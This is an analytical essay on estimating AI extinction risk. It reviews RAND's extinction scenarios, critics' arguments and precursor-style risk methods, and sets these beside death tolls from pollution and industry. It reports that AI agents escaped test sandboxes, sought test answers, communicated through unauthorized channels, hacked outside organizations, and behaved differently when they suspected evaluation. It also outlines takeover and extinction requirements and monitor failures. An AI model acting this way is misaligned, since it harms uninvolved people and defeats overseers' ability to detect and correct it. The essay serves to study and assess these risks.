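Even if Carlsmith's estimate were exactly right, we still wouldn't know how likely AI is to kill everyone. RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied that question more closely than most.

RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. It found that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. It did not expect more danger from supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets, so the increase must come from the hazards that people create or make worse, including AI, though a rising risk can still be small.

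In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a catastrophe with survivors as extinction.

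"Conclusively" is a strict standard. A scenario with a 5% chance of killing everyone could fail to meet it, although no regulator would ignore a risk that large. The study is therefore more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating probabilities.

#### Nuclear war

The team considered several ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could gain control of weapons through computer networks.

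But even launching all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

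#### Pathogens

Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. To leave only 3,000 of eight billion people alive, a disease would have to kill about 99.99996%. Vermeer's team still thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly.

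The main obstacle to killing everyone with a pandemic is that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI system would have to find and kill them after the pandemic had killed the people who run its power plants and data centers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

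#### Heating the planet

The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

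The RAND team wrote that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat" and might disprove its hypothesis. The team was unsure what AI would contribute, since a human group with enough factories could do the same. Either the AI or the group would have to hide a very large manufacturing effort from international monitors. This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and it depends on the chemical industry, which governments already know how to inspect.

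#### What the AI system would need

The researchers also considered combinations. A less lethal pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centers, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. In every case, they concluded, an AI system would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
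- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and fail to notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster.

According to the study, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. At Bhopal, thousands of people died although nobody was trying to kill them. If the RAND team is right, extinction by AI would be more like sabotage or war than an accident like Bhopal, and records of industrial accidents would be a poor guide to how likely it is.

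Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that an AI must aim for extinction to cause it. In their account, people die as a side effect, as insects do when a builder clears a field. A superintelligence that wanted as much computing power as possible might build power plants and factories until the planet was too hot for people. The RAND team imagined AI secretly producing warming gases to kill everyone, but a system that already controlled the world's industry could heat the planet openly, for some other reason.

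### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, made a related objection to the study, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system might similarly take control by showing that resistance was pointless, or by manipulating people so well that hardly anyone resisted.

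Once in control, the system would have as much time as it needed. It could use any method, including ones the RAND team did not consider, and it could pay or force people to do the work. The Observatory also questioned whether a list of three methods that people have thought of can predict the plans of something much more intelligent.

This reply weakens much of the RAND analysis. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to killing everyone with a pandemic within a few months, but they are a much smaller obstacle if an AI system has a century to find them. A system in control could also build robots and automated power plants before harming the people it depended on, and it would no longer need to hide a chemical factory.

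An AI system with enough time to kill everyone would still need a motive. In the Dutch example, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews and left most other inhabitants alive, because of what they wanted. If people lost control of an AI system, the probability that everyone then dies would likewise depend on the system's goals. The Observatory has a good argument that extinction would become possible after a loss of control, but a weaker one that it would become likely.

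An extinction scenario also has to explain how the system gets control. Carlsmith lists what could help, including stolen money, extra computing power, hacked infrastructure and paid human labor, and notes that each has limits. A system that is excellent at hacking still has to beat the defenses of its time, some of which will use AI. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide. The system might not need violence, since it could gain a great deal of power by selling useful services.

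Another group at RAND did study loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments prepare emergency plans for it, which only make sense if people can sometimes regain control. The extinction argument requires a lasting loss of control, so even a confirmed incident of the kind the report describes would not prove the argument's last premise.

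### Critics who think the danger is avoidable

Newport doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and he also argues that companies could simply stop building the dangerous systems. He describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that uses a language model to choose its next step, carries out that step, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents every day. Newport says OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

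He worries about a narrow, unusual class of agents. He says their developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, place few limits on what they may do, and let them run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

Newport therefore rejects Carlsmith's premise about incentives. If he is right, the danger resembles a toxic chemical for which a factory has a cheap substitute, and the obvious response is to make the company switch. He also identifies things a regulator could check, such as whether an agent has access to hacking tools.

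His claim about revenue is hard to believe, though. Anthropic told investors that its models do more and more of its research, and an agent that can work for days without help is worth much more than one that needs a person every few minutes. The companies could give up hacking tools more easily than long unsupervised runs, which are a large part of what they hope to sell.

Pressure also comes from outside the market. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China for the most capable AI would encourage both to cut corners on safety, and that humanity as a whole could lose. They think the race may still be avoidable because China does not yet appear bent on it. Avoiding it requires governments to cooperate, which is much harder than a decision by two companies.

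Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question another link in the argument, between ability and power. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. For instance, AI might discover drugs much faster, but those drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. They criticize the heads of AI companies for ignoring such bottlenecks and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same.

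Kapoor and Narayanan had developed part of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. Their objection directly challenges the picture of AI systems as agents competing with people for power.

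Slow institutions would give people more time to notice problems and respond, and would probably delay a takeover in which businesses and governments gradually handed decisions to AI. But a drug company waits for clinical trials because the law requires it, and an AI system willing to break the law would not wait. The bottlenecks that would slow it down are physical, such as the time needed to build factories and run experiments. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some military countermeasures.

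Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI systems are close to automating AI research. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they think the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks is growing. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is evidence against imminent recursive self-improvement, but the test covered only agents from 2026. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly because they take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously.

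They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on aligning every model or on keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense. Vermeer similarly recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases that could overheat the planet, and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers.

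## Tests of AI systems and incidents so far

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers so that others can learn from one crew's near miss.

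Nuclear regulators also use near misses to estimate probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a program for this in 1979, which the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates to shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that would have badly damaged a reactor's core if more things had gone wrong. NRC staff identify the safeguards that failed and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too.

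Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second one works, so nothing happens. If that generator fails once in 50 attempts, and the staff would then fail to restore power in time once in 10, the probability of core damage given the storm and the first failure was

1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event at a nuclear plant as a precursor if it had at least a 1 in a million chance of leading to a core accident, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. One NRC annual report recorded 138 precursors in a decade. The last significant one before that report was in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Adding up the probabilities for all plants gives a rough idea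 of how many core accidents to expect, even in a period that had none.

This method requires a known path from the near miss to the disaster, failure rates for the safeguards that held, and a reasonably complete record of events. AI developers had some serious near misses in the summer of 2026.

### The summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. They discussed the tasks with one another through channels they were not supposed to have. The test had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed.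 Some agents refused to take part. At least one dropped its objections after another agent told it to go ahead.

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of that activity. The monitors OpenAI had at the time were not running on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

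Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also attacked real organizations during hacking exercises. Someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the company had told the models that they were in a simulation.

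By September Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed the incidents on two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and the other was recklessness. Anthropic's researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

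LeCun's explanation, that developers built leaky sandboxes, still explains part of this. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But the explanation doesn't fit a third case well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave models internet access for a test, and Mythos 5 used it to act against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this serious, though it caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tighter limits on internet access might have prevented the incident but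 would not have changed that behavior.

All three organizations paused some of their work. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible. It also paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

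Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense. It suspended its hacking tests until it had software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. UK AISI resumed most of its tests around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

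### Tests that a model may recognize

Developers also try to provoke this kind of behavior in tests. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

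A drop that large probably reflects a real improvement. But by then Anthropic knew which failures to look for, so the low score is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The company's tests before release had shown no sign of the problems that came out in the summer.

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In AISI's own tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

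Imagine a model that always behaves well when it suspects a test. Call the share of tests in which it is suspicious s, and the rate at which it misbehaves the rest of the time b. Then

misbehavior seen in tests = (1 − s) × b

If a model thinks it is being tested in 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those, its measured rate of misbehavior can't exceed 4%, even if it misbehaves every time it thinks nobody is testing it. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure that rate more precisely.

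Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this imaginary model. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. The calculation only shows that a low score can't rule out a high rate of misbehavior in real use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had raised a similar concern in March about an earlier Anthropic model (METR, 2026).

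A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing around it is real. When Anthropic re-created a flawed hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when it occurs in a simulation. I think they are right, because Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems while claiming they were simulated. Good results from a suspicious model are weaker evidence than bad ones.

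### The reassuring evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The summer's incidents don't overturn the February judgment. OpenAI's agents had free access to other people's computers for several days, but once staff understood what was happening, they shut the agents down and encrypted the model. Anthropic's models did not copy themselves elsewhere. OpenAI nonetheless wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". This is compatible with that judgment if OpenAI means temporary incidents.

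Newport cites OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records, which found no high-severity incident. This result can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how often such incidents occur. If each record had a probability p of containing one, the chance of finding none in N records would be (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/N. For 30 million records, the upper limit is about 1 in 10 million per record, provided that the records are independent and the scan misses nothing.

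That is good evidence about ordinary coding work, but the rate depends heavily on which records a company includes. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found six in which a model broke into a real organization, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding another such run, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower for almost the same set of events.

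Scans can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. When the company tried some of its newer monitoring software on the Mythos 5 transcript, the software mistook the attack for a simulation because of the model's written reasoning.

A letter from the office of US Representative Casar complained that one incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. The first two victim organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either.

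### METR's estimate of faster progress

Recursive self-improvement will partly determine how soon models much more capable than today's arrive, and METR has produced some of the most direct evidence on it. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

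METR estimated that Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

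If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. So AI is already helping substantially to build better AI.

In a runaway process, each generation of models would speed up the research further. A single doubling doesn't establish this, because one comparison between two periods can't show whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But the estimate mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't resolve the doubts that Kapoor and colleagues raised about open-ended research.

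Outsiders also can't check much of the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Faster research progress is not evidence about what goals a more capable system would have.

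### From an incident to a probability

The incidents and tests support parts of the loss-of-control argument. To complete assigned tasks, AI agents have sought access and resources that nobody gave them, as the argument predicts. They have also cooperated without permission and persisted after signs that they were harming outsiders. Before 2026, people who worried about such behavior had to rely more on theory and artificial demonstrations.

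To get a probability of extinction from the Hugging Face incident, someone would have to follow the NRC's method and estimate the chance that every remaining safeguard would also have failed. The agents would have had to keep running after people discovered them, and they would have needed control of weapons or factories, a reason to use them against everyone, and a method that left no survivors.

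If there are four such steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in extinction. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of extinction was 1 in a trillion. Nothing that happened in the summer helps to choose between these estimates, because none of the agents reached the later steps. A plant operator can start a backup generator a thousand times to measure how often it fails, but nobody can repeatedly test whether humanity would survive a hostile AI system.

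AI systems and their safeguards also keep changing. A failure rate measured for a generator last year is probably still about right, but a rate measured on Mythos 5 fell from 39% to 3.1% within months, and the next change could raise it.

When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Raising the rating was sensible, but Anthropic gave no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether it thinks the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

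A count of AI incidents doesn't show how serious they were. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but almost all of them could be trivial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks events at nuclear plants by how close each came to damaging the reactor core. There is no agreed way to rank AI incidents by how close they came to disaster.

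AI developers could start by estimating something more modest than the risk of extinction. The NRC's calculation stops at damage to the reactor core, before any estimate of deaths. Developers could similarly estimate how likely an agent that has escaped its test environment is to reach outside systems before someone stops it. They could measure this with deliberate trials on closed networks, and a regulator could set a limit on it.

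## Deaths counted from industry, pollution and AI today

As far as anyone knows, the AI break-ins of summer 2026 killed nobody. Air pollution, dangerous work and heat kill millions of people every year, and a small part of that pollution now comes from generating electricity for AI.

### How researchers count deaths

The most direct way to count deaths is to go through death certificates, police reports and accident investigations, which record who died and why. This works well for falls from scaffolding but badly for air pollution, which mostly kills through heart disease, strokes and lung disease that people also get for other reasons. In 2020 a London coroner ruled that air pollution had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with asthma. She was apparently the first person in Britain to have air pollution recorded as a cause of death.

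For causes like this, researchers estimate attributable deaths, meaning deaths that would not have happened when they did without the exposure. They start from the relative risk (RR), which is the death rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If 100 of every 10,000 unexposed people die in a year and the relative risk is 1.25, then 125 of every 10,000 exposed people die. The exposure accounts for 25 of those 125 deaths:

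attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%

In a city where everyone breathes the polluted air and 50,000 people die each year, 10,000 deaths would be attributable to the pollution. The formula covers only deaths among people exposed to it. If half the city had clean air, pollution would account for 25 of every 225 deaths in the whole city, or about 11%.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses the same fraction and lets the relative risk rise with the concentration of PM2.5, the fine particles that do most of the harm. How steeply it rises is uncertain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) screening model, which *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also applied to data centers, has a high and a low setting. At about 20 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic meter, the high setting gives a relative risk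 of 1.25, which attributes 20% of deaths to the pollution. The low setting attributes 12%.

Nobody can say which people make up an attributable toll, and some of them may have died only months early.

### The yearly tolls

Air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, about one in eight worldwide, according to the Health Effects Institute (2025), an American research organization. Outdoor fine particles (PM2.5) accounted for 4.9 million, household air pollution, largely from cooking fires, for 2.8 million, and ozone for 470,000. These figures add up to slightly more than the total because the causes overlap.

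Researchers estimate the death toll from air pollution with a model that combines pollution measurements from monitors and satellites with differences in death rates found by studies that follow large groups of people for years. Their totals still differ. Han and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of 4.2 million deaths from outdoor air pollution in 2019. One difficulty is that each extra unit of PM2.5 does less harm in air that is already dirty, as the blogger Masley explains in *A crash course on US air pollution*. Estimates for the most polluted cities therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve relating PM2.5 to deaths.

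Work killed about 2.93 million people in 2019, according to the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO, 2023). The organization attributes 2.6 million of these deaths to disease and 330,000 to accidents (Carrier Management, 2024). Most governments record fatal accidents, though many records are incomplete, while the disease figure relies on estimates of the share of deaths from each disease that work causes. In 2026 the organization linked more than 840,000 deaths a year to long hours, job insecurity, harassment and similar pressures (Sylhet Mirror, *Over 840,000 die annually from work-related psychosocial risks*, 2026). Adding that number to the earlier total would probably count many people twice.

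Deaths from climate change are harder to isolate. Heat killed an estimated 546,000 people a year from 2012 to 2021, up from 335,000 in the 1990s, according to Devex's *Experts warn of spike in heat deaths as countries backpedal on climate*. SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data* notes that two other research projects reached similar totals by different methods. But people also died of heat before the climate warmed, and the world's population has grown since the 1990s.

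Lancet Countdown (2025), a yearly review of climate and health, reports that the death rate from heat has risen 23% since the 1990s. At the old rate, today's population would have about 444,000 heat deaths a year, so the increase accounts for roughly 100,000 more. This is a crude estimate of the effect of recent warming, because the 1990s were already warmer than preindustrial times, and air conditioning and aging also change the death rate. It leaves out deaths from floods, crop failures and wildfire smoke. The review also attributes "millions of unnecessary deaths each year" to delays in climate action, which must include much more than heat.

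The table roughly compares these tolls with the risk of extinction. For each toll, it gives the annual probability of extinction that would produce the same number of expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

| Cause | Deaths per year | Yearly extinction probability with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 7.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Work, accidents and disease together | 2.93 million | 1 in 2,700 |
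| Heat | 546,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is therefore about as bad as air pollution by this measure, and Hubinger's lower bound of 10% is about ten times worse. The extinction figure could be wrong by a factor of thousands, compared with a factor of two for the air pollution figure.

### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Banqiao

Even a single disaster can lack an agreed death toll. At Bhopal, the state government confirmed 3,787 deaths from the gas. Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days and another 15,000 over the next two decades. Many victims lived in crowded settlements beside the plant, and relatives and officials buried or cremated bodies quickly, often without records. The later deaths came from damaged lungs and other illnesses, so any count of them depends on how many are attributed to the gas.

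At Chernobyl in 1986, two workers died from the explosion and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within months. Those deaths were recorded directly, while the larger figures are forecasts of cancer deaths. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Researchers who included the rest of Europe estimated about 16,000 deaths by 2065, and Greenpeace estimated 93,000.

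The wider forecasts come from multiplying a very small risk by hundreds of millions of people. Forecasters generally assume that no dose of radiation is safe and that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. Even if the figure of 16,000 is right, nobody could identify those deaths among the tens of millions of Europeans who will die of cancer in the same period.

The Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller dams in China's Henan province collapsed in August 1975 after a typhoon. Official figures put the number of people drowned at about 26,000. Estimates that include deaths from the epidemics and famine that followed range from about 171,000 to 230,000. The toll is uncertain partly because it is unclear which later deaths to include, and partly because the Chinese government kept the details secret for decades.

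The higher estimates of Bhopal's death toll are close to the number of people air pollution kills in a day. The highest estimate for Banqiao equals about eleven days of air pollution deaths.

### Pollution from data centers

Han and colleagues estimated that pollution from US data centers caused 433 deaths in 2023, with a range of 320 to 546. They attributed 401 of these to the power plants that supply the data centers and the rest to diesel backup generators. They projected about 700 to 1,260 deaths in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows, and about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms if growth is high.

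These figures depend on several assumptions. If data centers use 5% of a region's electricity, the model assigns them 5% of the pollution from that region's power plants. Han and colleagues assume that backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and they apply Virginia's generator emissions to the whole country. The model's baseline reflects regulations as of May 2018. The researchers call the results a first-order approximation and warn against using them to judge a particular site.

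Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, instead simulated which power plants generate more electricity to supply data centers. Those are mostly fossil fuel plants, since wind farms and nuclear reactors tend to run whenever they can. The researchers estimated 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone, which is about 50% higher than Han and colleagues' figure. Their method seems better suited to estimating the deaths that data centers add, though the two estimates are close for this kind of work.

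Most of the harm from data centers' air pollution is not from AI. Muller put the damage from their local air pollution in 2025 at $4.59 billion and valued each death at about $10 million, which implies around 460 deaths. He assumed that AI used about 15% of data centers' electricity, which would make its share roughly 70 deaths. Cryptocurrency mining caused a quarter of the total damage. AI's share is probably growing quickly, since electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

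Masley argues that readers of Han and colleagues' paper can easily overestimate the national harm. He puts American deaths from outdoor air pollution at 83,000 a year, of which 433 would be about 0.5%. Han and colleagues also describe the national burden as modest. Their stronger finding is that the burden falls unevenly, with households in the worst-affected counties bearing about seven times the average cost. Masley agrees that local problems are real, and his clearest example is xAI.

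The climate effect is larger and more speculative. Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand. In 2025, the IEA projected that their emissions would rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The IEA has since raised the 2035 figure to about 350 million. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* attributes 0.5% of global emissions to data centers.

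*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimated that, in a scenario with about 4°C of warming, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, one year of data center emissions would kill about 40,000 people over the rest of the century, far more than the local air pollution does. The number would be much smaller with less warming. Muller, who measured damage in dollars, similarly found that greenhouse gases account for 80% of the damage from American data centers.

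### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. To power the second, it brought in gas turbines at Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, which had a combined capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. Mississippi classed the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, which exempted them from the usual permits and emission limits for a power plant.

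Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the data center. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers rose by about half compared with the previous two years, after they subtracted changes in the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The pollution grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind of them. About 116,000 people live in the most affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

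Qiang and colleagues then used an air quality model to estimate about 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 using a relative risk from a more recent study. The model covers only one kind of particle, which forms slowly as the exhaust drifts, so half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers from the site. The estimate leaves out ozone, soot from the turbines themselves and asthma from nitrogen dioxide, which mostly affects people nearby. Fitting exhaust-cleaning equipment to the turbines that lack it, as xAI has done with 14 others at the site, would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

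The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the turbines under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that they emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Qiang and colleagues estimated nitrogen oxide emissions at about 1,900 metric tons a year, based on April to July, when the site was still adding turbines.

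The Trump administration tried and failed to have the suit dismissed, as Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reported in October. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss it. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she rejected the argument that the turbines are mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

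### Deaths linked to AI products

Most evidence of deaths involving AI products comes from individual records. In 2024, the US road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which drivers had apparently misused the system. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, a very different kind of AI from the models that prompted the extinction warnings.

Chatbots are closer to those models, and the claims about them are mostly still allegations. By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, some of which may not involve a death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits. One also concerns a 15-year-old who died, possibly the boy in the Focal's article, so a count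 of deaths based on news stories could include him twice.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the death of a woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication, and notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping it contributed to her death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) covers suits that allege that chatbots also played a role in killings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

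The lawsuits are not enough to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent overall. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so about 90,000 of a chatbot's billion typical users would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising or lowering their risk by 1% would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year. Lawsuits would cover only some of the deaths caused and none of those prevented. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need a relative risk from comparing similar users and nonusers, as they have for air pollution, but people who confide in a chatbot may already differ from those who don't.

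### What a record with no extinctions can show

AI has caused no extinctions, and a clean record does put some limit on a risk. The rule applied earlier to OpenAI's coding-agent records also works for years. The upper bound is the yearly probability p that would leave only a 5% chance of n years without the event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

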